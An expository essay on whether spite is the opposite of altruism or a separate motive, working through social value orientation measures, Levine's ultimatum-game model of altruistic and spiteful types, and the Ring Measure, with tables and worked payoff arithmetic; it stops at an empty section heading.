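# Is Spite the Opposite of Altruism or a Separate Motive?

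## What it would mean for spite to be the opposite of altruism

Altruism is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to raise another person's, without expecting to gain later. Spite is a willingness to make the same sacrifice to lower the other person's payoff, also without expecting to gain later. A payoff is what someone gets from a decision, usually counted in money or points. Economists often place the two motives at opposite ends of one scale, with selfishness in the middle. Psychologists who study social motives tend to sort people into types, and they distinguish people who want to come out ahead of others from people who only want a lot for themselves.

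Suppose someone dividing money with a stranger can either keep 100 units and give the stranger 50, or keep 85 and give the stranger 15. Choosing the second option costs the decider 15 and the stranger 35, yet some people choose it. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) uses these two options as the ends of a nine-step scale. Each unit was worth 50 Swiss cents, so if a lottery picked that choice for payment, a subject who had chosen 85/15 over 100/50 gave up 7.50 francs to reduce the other person's payment by 17.50.

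In ordinary life, people have many reasons to make a harmful choice. They may want a reputation as someone dangerous to cross, want revenge for a past wrong, or expect to face a weaker rival next time. Researchers remove these reasons with one-shot anonymous allocation tasks, in which the decider chooses once how to divide payoffs with a stranger who has done nothing and cannot respond, and neither learns who the other is. Psychologists also call these tasks decomposed games. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, describe them as abstract representations of situations in which people's outcomes depend on one another. Subjects might also make a harmful choice because they misunderstand the task, so Murphy and colleagues had them write down the two payoffs after marking the scale.

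Anonymity controls what people can expect to gain, but it cannot undo the habits they bring with them. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) raise the possibility that people who pay to punish in the laboratory may do so because it differs from the settings in which human psychology evolved. The definition of spite used here would still hold in that case, because it concerns what the decider expects and leaves open how the taste for harm arose.

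### The motives behind the choice

Once later gain is out of the way, what remains is how the decider values the two payoffs. The simplest description is a weight on the other's payoff, b: how much one unit for the other person counts for the decider, when one unit for the self counts as 1. The decider then picks the option with the highest value of

own payoff + b × other's payoff.

With b = 0, the options 100/50 and 85/15 are worth 100 and 85, so the decider takes 100/50. With b = 1, they are worth 150 and 100, and the choice is the same. With b = −1, they are worth 50 and 70, so the decider takes 85/15. The exact value of b between 0 and −1 at which the choice switches depends on how much the decider must give up for each unit the other person loses.

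In *Self-Interest and Beyond*, Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007) distinguish six orientations people can adopt towards each other's outcomes. Of these, only competition and aggression lead to 85/15.

| Orientation | Goal | 100/50 | 85/15 | Choice | Weight b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | highest payoff for the other | 50 | 15 | 100/50 | positive, without limit |
| Cooperation | highest sum | 150 | 100 | 100/50 | 1 |
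| Equality | smallest gap | 50 | 70 | 100/50 | no fixed value |
| Individualism | highest own payoff | 100 | 85 | 100/50 | 0 |
| Competition | highest own payoff minus the other's | 50 | 70 | 85/15 | −1 |
| Aggression | lowest payoff for the other | 50 | 15 | 85/15 | negative, without limit |

Social value orientation (SVO) is a person's preference among ways of dividing payoffs between self and another. Research on SVO usually merges cooperation and equality into one prosocial category. A wish for equality cannot explain choosing 85/15, because the decider is ahead in both options and 85/15 widens the gap. When someone starts out behind, however, harming the other person can bring the two payoffs closer together.

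A competitor and an aggressor would both choose 85/15, but the competitor wants the largest lead over the stranger, while the aggressor wants the stranger to get as little as possible. Between 100/50 and 40/15, the competitor picks 100/50 because it gives a lead of 50 rather than 25, while the aggressor gives up 60 to take 35 from the stranger. Between 100/50 and 160/100, the competitor picks 160/100 because the lead grows to 60, even though the stranger's payoff doubles. The aggressor stays with 100/50. Van Lange and colleagues accordingly group competition with individualism as "proself" orientations and call only aggression "antisocial". According to Liu and colleagues, people seldom display aggression in these tasks, and pure altruism is also rare. The tasks may partly explain the lack of altruists, since they involve strangers and rarely include anything that would prompt altruism, such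 as another person's suffering.

Both the competitor and the aggressor show spite, as defined here, when they choose 85/15. Some authors define spite more narrowly. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) treat it as harm as an end in itself, with any resulting benefit secondary. The competitor is a borderline case under that definition, because the stranger's loss serves the lead by being part of it rather than by causing it later.

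The definition should include a cost to the agent because this helps distinguish spite from indifference when measuring it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a paper by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton on conflict between AI systems, defines a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions, and does not require the agent to bear a cost. This is a reasonable account of a motive, but it is hard to use for measurement because an agent that does harm at no cost to itself may simply be indifferent to others' welfare, which is the case b = 0. Watson and colleagues object on similar grounds to earlier experiments on spite in which subjects could reduce someone's earnings at no cost to themselves.

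Evolutionary biologists use "spite" differently, to mean behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness of both actor and recipient, whatever the actor's motive. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) uses the word this way.

Punishment of wrongdoing also falls outside the question. In the definition Raihani and Bshary adopt, punishment responds to cheating, leaves the punisher worse off at first, and benefits the punisher later when the target behaves better. Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference between punishment and spite with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees mostly removed a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, while capuchins did so whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Punishment and spite are harder to distinguish in people.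 Raihani and Bshary conclude that people who punish are often trying to equalize or raise their own payoff relative to the target's, and Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as a form of spite when the agent values the harm for its own sake. Harm that follows an offence could come from either motive, so harm to someone who has given no offence is clearer evidence of spite.

### The continuum claim: one number per person

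The claim that spite is the opposite of altruism can mean three different things, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

The continuum claim gives each agent a single value of b, which is above zero for altruists, zero for the selfish and below zero for the spiteful. Murphy and colleagues take this view of SVO, which they call a continuous quantity, the amount a person will sacrifice to make someone else better off or "perhaps worse off". *Pathways to antisocial behavior* gives a clinical version, placing antisocial behaviour on a continuum with prosocial behaviour and describing it as a diminished ability or willingness to act prosocially. That description extends only as far as indifference, since a person with no willingness to help a stranger would ignore them. Spite also involves giving something up to make the stranger worse off, and the continuum claim has to hold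 that this motive is the same quantity continuing below zero.

Finding a person who pays both to help and to harm the same stranger in the same circumstances would count against the claim, because no single value of b permits both choices. If b is positive, paying to harm the stranger leaves the decider worse off through both the payment and the stranger's loss. If b is negative, paying to help leaves the decider worse off through both the payment and the stranger's gain.

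Sadrieh and Schröder (2016), in *Materialistic, pro-social, anti-social, or mixed*, found something close to this. About a third of their subjects chose to give some payoffs, destroy some and keep some, and within that group giving and destruction were positively correlated. A single fixed weight does not easily explain that result. A defender of the continuum could reply that the weight may shift with circumstances, such as who is ahead, so each situation has its own b and the person's choices are consistent. Or some subjects may destroy out of curiosity. Watson and colleagues suspect this happens in experiments that offer only harm or inaction, where harm may appeal because it is more novel.

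Watson and colleagues therefore let participants help or harm a partner using a single slider. Participants could spend up to ten points, each of which raised or lowered the partner's score by three, and they knew that the partner could not respond. Overall, participants tended towards altruism. This design deals with the lure of novelty, but it cannot identify someone who would both help and harm, because a slider has only one position at a time. A single decision will therefore always look consistent with a continuum. Testing the claim requires repeated choices that mix chances to help with chances to harm under constant circumstances.

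### The type claim: competitors as a distinct group

According to the type claim, competitors form a group of their own, with a gap or break between them and individualists. This is compatible with the continuum claim. For example, the pupils and teachers of a primary school are two kinds of people, but their heights can all be measured on the same scale, where they form two clusters.

A smooth spread of b from zero down to −1 and beyond, with no thinning out in the middle, would count against the type claim, as would gradual changes in trust, cooperation and other behaviour along that range. A cluster near −1, or an abrupt change in some behaviour there, would support the claim. The output of a test with fixed categories is not evidence either way. The Triple Dominance Measure, a set of nine choices that each offer a prosocial, an individualistic and a competitive option, would sort people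 into three groups even if the population varied smoothly.

Studies reviewed in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* found that competitors take longer to decide than individualists. The explanation given is that competitors have to weigh two payoffs, while individualists can look at one. But only an agent with b = 0 can ignore the other's payoff, so the continuum also predicts slower choices by competitors, and the finding does not help decide whether they are a separate type. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* also compared the Triple Dominance groups on the Slider Measure, with 8,021 participants from 31 countries and regions. This measure turns a person's answers on six payoff scales into an angle that rises with concern for the other. Prosocials averaged about 31 degrees, individualists 15 and competitors 7. Competitors may well be a distinct group, but on this evidence they also lie further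 along the same continuum, with less concern for the other than individualists have.

A separate label, then, does not prove a separate dimension. Five of the six orientations in the table are positions on one line, counting the two extremes that the line approaches but never reaches. Equality is the exception, because a decider who wants it prefers the other person to gain when the decider is ahead and to lose when the decider is behind. Psychologists usually draw the motives on a circle, which can represent more of them than a line can, but naming a point on the circle does not add a dimension. A new dimension requires something that can vary while everything else stays fixed.

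### The independence claim: two separate tendencies

Under the independence claim, people's willingness to harm others varies separately from their willingness to help. Describing a person would therefore take two numbers, one for helping and one for harming, and the person could be high on both, low on both, or high on only one.

The claim that spite is a separate motive would fail if what people will pay to help a stranger were enough to predict what they will pay to harm one, and if everything that raised one lowered the other. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the patterns to look for. Some traits predict helping but have little to do with harming. Extraversion, for example, predicts volunteering. Anger predicts aggression and has a much weaker link with helping. Empathy goes with more help and less harm, while disinhibition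 can increase both. If a single number determined both help and harm, and a trait acted only through that number, only the empathy pattern would be possible.

In their own data, on 176,216 people in 78 countries, people who focused more on others showed more prosocial and less antisocial behaviour, consistently across countries. But people who focused more on themselves, which includes pursuing power and achievement, tended to show more of both, although the link with prosocial behaviour varied a good deal between countries. *Altruism and Antisocial Behavior* reports that the two tendencies are uncorrelated and appear to have different sources. Altruism was linked mainly to family and other environments and to positive emotionality, while antisocial behaviour was linked mainly to genes, environments outside the family, negative emotionality and a lack of constraint.

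These findings are good evidence that antisocial behaviour is more than a shortage of altruism. They are weaker evidence about spite, because antisocial behaviour is a much wider category. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, for example, include theft, which benefits the thief. A person can steal without putting a negative weight on the victim's payoff, as long as the weight is small and they have an opportunity. People could each have a single b and still differ in how much they steal, depending on temptation and self-control.

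A weak correlation between helping and harming in allocation tasks would also be weak evidence for the independence claim. If 59 of 100 people would pay to help and 3 others would pay to harm, roughly the shares of prosocials and competitors that Murphy and colleagues found, then nobody does both, as the continuum claim requires. But the correlation is only about −0.2 because harm is so rare, and in a small sample that is easy to mistake for no relation. People who do both are far more informative, provided they do both to the same stranger, at a stated price, and with nothing else changed between the two decisions.

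## The model with a single weight on another's payoff

Under the continuum claim, each agent has a single weight b and maximizes u = own payoff + b × other's payoff. Francis Edgeworth described such a weight in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), before there were any experiments on it. He wrote about people who are neither pure egoists nor pure utilitarians, and for whom another person's happiness "counts for a fraction" of their own. When two such people bargain, each maximizes their own utility plus a fraction of the other's. Edgeworth called the fraction a coefficient of effective sympathy. As it rises, the range of bargains they might agree on narrows towards the one with the greatest total happiness. Edgeworth expected the fraction to shrink with social distance, so one person could have different fractions for different people. His fractions were all positive, but later economists, who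 weighed money rather than happiness, added spite to the model by letting b fall below zero.

### What an agent will pay to help or harm

Suppose an agent can pay c to raise the other person's payoff by g. Paying changes the agent's utility u by −c + bg, where b is the weight on the other person's payoff, so the agent pays only if b > c/g. If the agent can instead pay c to lower the other person's payoff by d, paying changes u by −c − bd, so the agent pays only if −b > c/d. The fractions c/g and c/d are the prices of raising and lowering the other person's payoff by one unit. Someone with b = 0.3 will pay up to 30 cents to give another person a dollar, and someone with b = −0.3 will pay up to 30 cents to make another person lose a dollar.

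In the choice between 100/50 and 85/15, for example, a person who picks 85/15 gives up 15 to reduce the other's payoff by 35, a ratio of about 0.43. Anyone who does so must have a weight b below −0.43. Those who pick 100/50 have a weight above −0.43 and may be altruistic, selfish or mildly spiteful. In the slider game of Watson and colleagues, each point that a participant gave up raised or lowered the partner's score by three, so the ratio was 1/3 in both directions, and a participant who gave up nothing could have had any weight between −1/3 and 1/3. A single choice therefore only puts a bound on b, and an experimenter has to vary the ratio to measure it.

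The linear form also implies that only the price matters, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten should not change anyone's choice. Since each unit given or destroyed counts as much as the last, an agent who finds the price worth paying should spend everything they can, and anyone else should spend nothing.

### Wanting to be ahead and wanting to harm

A negative b looks like a wish to harm, but a wish to be ahead can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose an agent cares about their own payoff and also, with strength k > 0, about their lead over the other person:

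u = own + k(own − other) = (1 + k) × own − k × other.

Dividing by 1 + k only changes the units of u, so it leaves every choice as it was. The result is

own − [k/(1 + k)] × other.

Linear relative-payoff concern is therefore equivalent to a weight of b = −k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the weight is −0.5, and with k = 9 it is −0.9. As k grows, the weight approaches −1 but never reaches it. A pure competitor, who cares only about the lead, has a weight of exactly −1.

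An agent with linear relative-payoff concern therefore never burns money one for one. Paying one unit to destroy one unit has a price of 1, so it requires −b > 1, and no value of k allows that. The trade leaves the gap between the two payoffs unchanged and makes the agent poorer. The argument covers anyone whose concern for the other person depends only on that gap, including people who weigh it differently when ahead and when behind. It does not cover someone who cares about the ratio of the two payoffs, because going from 100/50 to 60/10 raises the ratio from 2 to 6.

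A taste for harm has no such limit. An agent who maximizes own − h × other can have any positive h. With h = 2, the agent would pay up to two dollars to destroy one of the other person's. Willingness to pay a dollar or more to destroy a dollar is therefore good evidence against a simple wish to be ahead. If an agent will pay only some smaller amount, either motive could explain it. For example, an agent with k = 1 and an agent with h = 0.5 will make the same choices in every two-person task.

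### Fitting the model to ultimatum bargaining

In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) asked whether one distribution of weights across the population could explain how people play several different games. The main evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the demand. Roth and colleagues had run this game in four countries, with a new opponent in each of ten rounds. Levine used only the last round, when people had had time to learn, scaled the sums to $10 and pooled the 130 demands into three groups.

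| Demand | Share of proposers | Acceptance rate | Price of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% | 1.00 |
| $6 | 52% | 82% | 0.67 |
| $7 | 20% | 65% | 0.43 |

A responder who rejects a demand of $7 gives up $3 and costs the proposer $7, so the responder pays 3/7 of a dollar for each dollar of harm. Rejecting an even split would cost the responder a full dollar for each dollar of harm, and no responder did it. Selfish responders would accept all three demands, so those who rejected one must have put a negative weight on that proposer's payoff.

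Self-interest also does not easily explain the proposers' demands. At these acceptance rates, asking for $5 earns $5 for certain, while asking for $6 earns about $4.90 on average and asking for $7 about $4.60. A selfish proposer who knew the rates would ask for half, but 72% of proposers asked for more.

Levine assumed that the three demands came from three types of people, in the same proportions among responders as among proposers. The altruistic type (28%) demands $5, the normal type (52%) demands $6 and the spiteful type (20%) demands $7. If only spiteful responders reject a $6 demand, 80% of responders accept it, close to the 82% who actually did. The 65% who accept a $7 demand would be all the altruists and about seven in ten of the normal type. Since people of the normal type split on this demand, they must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting it.

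### Why a fixed weight fails

Suppose first that each type has one fixed weight, which it applies to everybody. A normal responder is indifferent to a $7 demand when 3 + 7b = 0, so b = −3/7. The same weight must then explain what normal people demand as proposers. A demand of $6, which responders accept 80% of the time, is worth

0.80 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = 3.43.

A demand of $7, which they accept 65% of the time, is worth

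0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = 3.71.

Normal proposers should therefore demand $7. But they are by definition the people who demand $6, so the fixed weight contradicts the data.

A proposer with a fixed weight prefers demanding $6 to demanding $5 or $7 only if the weight is between about −0.11 and −0.20. With a higher weight they would prefer $5, and with a lower one $7. So normal people appear mildly spiteful when they make demands and two to four times as spiteful when they respond to a greedy one. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, and none could explain this difference.

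Costa-Gomes and Zauner (2001), in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, estimated average weights for each role and country in the same experiments and found a similar problem. Responders put a negative weight on proposers' earnings in all four countries. Proposers put a negative weight on responders' earnings in the United States and Slovenia, but in Israel and Japan they maximized their own expected payoff. If the weight were a fixed trait, it should not depend on which role a person plays.

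### A weight that responds to the other person

Levine's solution is to make the weight depend on the other person's character as well as one's own. Person i has a coefficient a_i between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists and negative for the spiteful. The weight that person i puts on person j's payoff is

b = (a_i + λa_j) / (1 + λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for everyone. With λ = 0 the weight is simply a_i. This is the fixed-weight model, which John Ledyard had discussed as an explanation for contributions to public goods. With λ = 1 the other person's character matters as much as one's own. People cannot observe each other's coefficients, so they go by their best guess, and a greedy demand suggests a spiteful proposer.

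For most of the analysis Levine uses λ = 0.45 and coefficients of −0.90 for the spiteful type, −0.22 for the normal type and 0.29 for the altruistic type. The formula then gives the weight each type puts on each other type's payoff.

| | Towards an altruist | Towards a normal person | Towards a spiteful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (28%) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal (52%) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
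| Spiteful (20%) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

This removes the contradiction. A normal responder who takes a $7 demand as a sign of spite puts a weight of −0.43 on that proposer's payoff, which makes them indifferent between accepting and rejecting. When normal people make demands themselves, they put a weight closer to zero on the other person, a stranger who has done nothing to them. They then slightly prefer demanding $6, which is worth 4.27 to them, to demanding $7, which is worth 4.25.

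In this model altruism and spite lie on a single scale, and each person has one coefficient on it. But whether someone helps or harms another person also depends on their opinion of that person. Levine's altruist will pay up to 29 cents to give another altruist a dollar and up to 8 cents to take a dollar from a spiteful person. So if the same person pays to help one stranger and to harm another, that is evidence for two separate motives only if they had the same opinion of both strangers.

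Responding to others' character also differs from caring about fair play. *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach* (Kerschbamer, 2013) classes the model as "type-based" because people in it care about what others are like, whereas people in reciprocity models care about how others have behaved or will behave. Levine saw this as an advantage because the model does not need a definition of fairness that works for every game.

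The coefficients are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The ultimatum data fit a coefficient anywhere from −0.30 to −0.10 for the normal type and from −1 to −0.73 for the spiteful type, and a λ between 0.22 and 0.58. Levine admits he chose values within these ranges "somewhat arbitrarily". The data barely limit the altruists' coefficient, since 0.10 and 0.90 both fit. With the values he chose, the theory would also have been consistent with everyone demanding $7 or everyone demanding $8.

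Because Levine restricts every coefficient to between −1 and 1, the weights stay in that range too. All the negative weights in the table could therefore belong to people who want to be ahead. An agent with k = 9, for instance, would have a weight of −0.90. Levine notes that spite may really be "competitiveness", a desire to outdo opponents. The model cannot distinguish the two motives, because it excludes from the start anyone who would give up a dollar to destroy a dollar of someone else's.

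### Testing the same weights in other games

To test the model on a game other than the one used to estimate its coefficients, Levine applied the same coefficients to McKelvey and Palfrey's data on the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of money or pass. Whoever takes it gets 80% and the other player gets 20%, and each pass doubles the pot. At the fourth and last move, player 2 can take $3.20 and leave player 1 with $0.80, or pass, which gives player 2 $1.60 and player 1 $6.40. A selfish player 2 would take the money. Knowing this, a selfish player 1 would take it one move earlier. By the same reasoning, player 1 would take it on the first move, but only 8% did.

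Among the player 2s who reached the last move, 18% passed, paying $1.60 to give the other player $5.60, or about $0.29 per dollar given. Since that share was smaller than the 28% of altruists in the ultimatum data, Levine inferred that altruists were indifferent at this price and set their coefficient at 0.29. He then tested the model on the earlier moves without adjusting any parameters.

Levine measured fit by expected loss, the utility players gave up by departing from the best choice under the model, given how others actually played. The loss was about 1.5 cents per player per game, against 14.5 cents for the selfish model. The individual losses and frequencies Levine lists add up to about 2.2 cents rather than 1.5, which is still far below the selfish figure. The selfish model fits badly because many players took the pot early, even though enough people gave money away at the end that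 a selfish player should have kept passing until the last move. Levine's normal type has a reason to take the pot early, since passing also enriches the opponent. At player 1's second move, taking is worth $1.55 to this type and passing $1.40.

The model fits public goods games less well. In an experiment by Isaac and Walker, each member of a group divided tokens between themselves and a common pool. A token was worth 1 to its owner if kept, and γ to every member, including the contributor, if put in the pool. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 1 − γ and gives the other n − 1 members (n − 1)γ in total, so the price of helping is (1 − γ)/[(n − 1)γ]. A person needs a coefficient above that price to contribute, because the other members are slightly spiteful on average (−0.21), which lowers the weight the person puts on their payoffs.

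| Return per token (γ) | Group size (n) | Price of helping | Coefficient needed | Predicted contributions | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 28% | 24% |

Levine's printed coefficients are about 0.09 lower because they omit the adjustment for the other members' character, but the predictions are the same. The model matches the totals well but not individual behaviour, because most contributors put in only some of their tokens, whereas a linear agent should put in all or none. The same people also played together repeatedly, so some may have contributed to encourage the others. A similar problem arises in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. People do give, although a linear agent who values their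 own dollar more than the other person's should give nothing.

Palfrey and Prisbrey remark in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* that subjects seem to give money away to be mean at least as often as to be nice. They also ran a four-person experiment that tests the price rule better, because it varied the contributor's cost and the others' benefit separately. In Levine's tabulation of their data, the price of helping falls in five steps from 0.56 to 0.03, and the share of people who contributed rises at every step, from 0 to 18, 27, 60, 67 and 79%. The rule predicts this pattern if people differ in their weights.

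The same data seriously undermine Levine's estimate of those weights. By that estimate, 72% of people put a negative weight on an average stranger's payoff and would therefore refuse to help even when helping is free. But when contributing cost nothing, 86 to 88% contributed. The remaining 12 to 14% may have been spiteful, or they may have made mistakes.

In some settings the weight has no effect on behaviour at all. Roth and colleagues also ran a market in which nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. Within seven rounds the price reached $9.95 or $10, as it would with selfish buyers. A buyer who bids low does not prevent the sale, so the $10 of value goes to other people instead. If a bid of x wins with probability p, its value to the buyer is

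10b + (1 − b) × p(10 − x).

For any b below 1, the buyer does best by maximizing p(10 − x), as a selfish buyer would. Selfish-looking behaviour in a competitive market is therefore no evidence that people are indifferent to one another.

### Whether so many people are spiteful

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, argues that if people were as spiteful as Levine's estimates imply, there would be massive amounts of vandalism. He reads the model as implying that 72% of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would give up more than 95 cents. These figures are somewhat too high, because under Levine's formula the normal type would give up at most about 22 cents against a stranger of average character, and the spiteful type about 69 cents. Vandals also risk getting caught, which makes the comparison with everyday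 life uncertain.

The experimental evidence against Levine's estimates is harder to dismiss. Rotemberg cites Charness and Rabin, who found that 73% of their subjects would give up 100 units so that another person could gain 400, or 0.25 units for each unit gained. Even Levine's altruists would refuse, because they put a weight of only 0.13 on an average stranger's payoff. Charness and Rabin also offered a choice between nothing for both people and 20 for the chooser with 80 for the other person. Almost everyone took the 20, whereas the spiteful fifth of Levine's population would have preferred nothing for both. In Kerschbamer's experiment, where the other person had no opportunity to act, fewer than 7% of subjects made choices consistent with spite.

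Levine had predicted that at least 20% of people would pay a modest amount to deprive a passive stranger of money, but already knew of one discouraging result. In a one-shot, four-player public goods game run by Van Huyck and colleagues, very few players were spiteful when they had the chance. Levine tried dividing the spite coefficients by the number of opponents, but the model still predicted more spite than was observed. One explanation Levine considers is that people in the ultimatum game are retaliating against the proposer's demand itself, as well as responding to what it reveals about the proposer's character.

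Rotemberg builds a model on a similar idea. Most people in it are mildly altruistic, but they expect some altruism from others. When someone shows less than they find acceptable, they become angry and enjoy harming that person. The weight they put on that person's payoff drops suddenly rather than in proportion to the person's character, so the model can explain rejections without assuming that most people dislike strangers. It is harder to explain with this model why some proposers ask for more than half and earn less as a result. Rotemberg suggests that they enjoy the gamble, although evidence on whether subjects like risk is mixed.

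Rotemberg's account of responders is more plausible than Levine's, since spite is common toward people who have made a greedy demand and rare toward people who have done nothing. Much of what Levine measured in the ultimatum game may therefore be punishment. Punishment still implies a negative weight on the other person's payoff, but that weight does not show how people treat someone who has not offended them.

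If Levine is right that weights respond to character, even a task with an anonymous and passive stranger would measure the subject's weight on the kind of person they imagine the stranger to be, rather than a_i itself. With λ = 0.45, a mild altruist with a coefficient of 0.10 who expects strangers to be as spiteful as Levine's worst type would put a weight of −0.21 on a stranger's payoff. On a test of social motives, this person would look much like someone of the normal type who expects strangers to be average. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would also have to ask what they believe about the stranger.

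## Social motives arranged on a circle

Psychologists began to separate social motives because ordinary experimental games mix them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In a version from *Social Propensities* (2017), both players get 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting adds 4 to a player's own payoff and 12 to their lead over the other player, whatever the other player does. A player may therefore defect to get more money or to beat the other player, and the choice does not show which.

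David Messick and Charles McClintock took up this problem in *Motivational Basis for Choice in Experimental Games* (1968). They distinguished the motives of joint gain (the sum of the two payoffs), own gain, and relative gain (one's own payoff minus the other's). They also pioneered the decomposed game, according to *Instruments*, a guide to measures used in research on social dilemmas. The Prisoner's Dilemma above decomposes into a choice between taking 4 for oneself and giving 8 to the other player. If both players make that choice, their payoffs add up to those of the original game. Experimenters can also present such choices on their own, with other pairs of payoffs for which the three motives lead to different choices.

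However, no pair of options can set own gain against both joint gain and relative gain, because own gain is the average of the two. An option that is better on both is also better on own gain. Between taking 4 and giving 8, the individualist takes 4, as the competitor does. Between 100/50 and 85/15, the individualist chooses 100/50, as the cooperator does. Researchers can recognize individualists only by combining such choices or by offering a third option. Individualism's position between cooperation and competition therefore follows from arithmetic and does not depend on data.

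### Motives as directions

Griesinger and Livingston (1973) turned this ordering into geometry in *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*. Each option becomes a point on a plane, with the decider's own payoff across and the other person's payoff up. A motive is a direction on the plane, and the decider picks whichever option lies farthest in that direction. Someone with direction θ maximizes

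own payoff × cos θ + other's payoff × sin θ.

The direction represents the relative weights on the two payoffs, and the motives that earlier researchers had defined are particular values of it.

| Direction | Motive | What the person maximizes | Weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruism | other's payoff | no finite value |
| 45° | Cooperation | own + other's | 1 |
| 0° | Individualism | own payoff | 0 |
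| −45° | Competition | own − other's | −1 |
| −90° | Aggression | other's loss | no finite value |
| −135° | Sadomasochism | both people's losses | none |
| 180° | Masochism | own loss | none |
| 135° | Martyrdom | other's − own | none |

Anyone who values their own payoff has a direction between −90° and 90°, where cos θ is positive. Dividing the formula by cos θ leaves their choices unchanged and gives

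own payoff + tan θ × other's payoff.

The weight b is therefore the tangent of the angle, and the right half of the circle expresses the single-weight model in angles. The coefficients of Levine's altruistic, normal and spiteful types correspond to about 16°, −12° and −42°. A linear concern for relative payoff can move a person's angle from 0° almost to −45°, but no further.

Equal changes in angle correspond to very unequal changes in the weight b. The first 45° below individualism take b from 0 to −1, and the next 45° cover all weights below −1. Averaging people's angles can therefore give a very different result from averaging their weights. Two people at 0° and −80° have an average angle of −40°, which corresponds to a weight of −0.84, but the average of their two weights is −2.8.

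Each person's position on the circle is a single number, the direction of their weights, because doubling the weights on both payoffs changes none of their choices. Unlike the single weight, the circle includes people who put no weight or a negative weight on their own payoff. A martyr would choose 50/50 over 100/50, giving up 50 without helping anyone. A spiteful person doesn't have to be like this and can value money as much as anyone else does. Altruism and aggression are opposite ends of the circle's vertical axis, with no separate axis for spite, so the model makes them opposites by construction and leaves no room for the claim that they are independent.

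### The Ring Measure

Wim Liebrand built a test on this picture, called the Ring Measure. It consists of 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on a circle centred on zero, so many of the payoffs are losses. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* gives as a sample item a choice between $14.50 for oneself with −$3.90 for the other person, and $13.00 with −$7.00. These are the points at −15° and −30° on a circle with a radius of $15, although the last figure should then be −$7.50. With that correction, choosing the second option over the first costs the decider $1.50 and the other person $3.60. Both points are equally far from the centre, so people should choose the one closer in angle to their own direction. The item therefore separates people above −22.5° from people below it, a cutoff equivalent to a weight of −0.41 on the other person's payoff.

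To score the test, the experimenter adds the 24 chosen points as vectors. The angle of the resulting vector is the person's SVO angle, and the vector's length measures how consistent the choices were.

A 32-choice version by van Dijk, Sonnemans and van Winden (1996), in *Social Ties in a Public Good Experiment*, has a radius of 500 cents and more closely spaced points around the common motives. Suppose someone with b = −0.3 takes this version. Four of their choices would look like this:

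| Options (self/other, in cents) | Value to this person | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 500/0 or 496/−65 | 500.0 or 515.5 | 496/−65 |
| 496/−65 or 483/−129 | 515.5 or 521.7 | 483/−129 |
| 483/−129 or 462/−191 | 521.7 or 519.3 | 483/−129 |
| 462/−191 or 433/−250 | 519.3 or 508.0 | 462/−191 |

Over the 32 choices, this person picks 483/−129 twice, its opposite −483/129 never, and every other point once. The points picked once cancel in opposite pairs, which leaves a total of 966/−258. Its length is 1,000, the maximum, and its angle is −15°, which corresponds to a weight of −0.27, slightly closer to zero than the person's true weight of −0.3.

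The same cancellation happens for anyone with a fixed direction, so a perfectly consistent person always scores at the point nearest their true direction. In Liebrand's version, with points every 15°, everyone with a weight between −0.13 and 0.13 scores 0°. Someone who would pay up to 13 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar would look like a pure individualist. The 32-choice version halves that band, but it has no points between −52.5° and −90°, so it cannot distinguish a weight of −1.2 from one of −2.9.

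Careless answers shorten the total, so researchers often drop anyone whose total is below 60% of the maximum. Van Dijk and colleagues used this rule and excluded 23 of their 140 subjects from at least one of two tests. They put the average length for random answers at 500, but random picks from their own items add up to only about a third of the maximum. The cut-off is therefore stricter than their figure implies.

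The test's reliability depends on the time between attempts. In the Amsterdam control group, 30 people took the test twice in one session with an unrelated task in between, and their two angles correlated at 0.87. Murphy and colleagues gave the 24-choice version to 44 people twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.60. Only 68% stayed in the same category. The one person classed as competitive the first time was classed as individualistic the second time, and one other person switched from individualistic to competitive. With so few competitors, these data cannot show whether competitiveness is a stable type.

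### Where people fall on the circle

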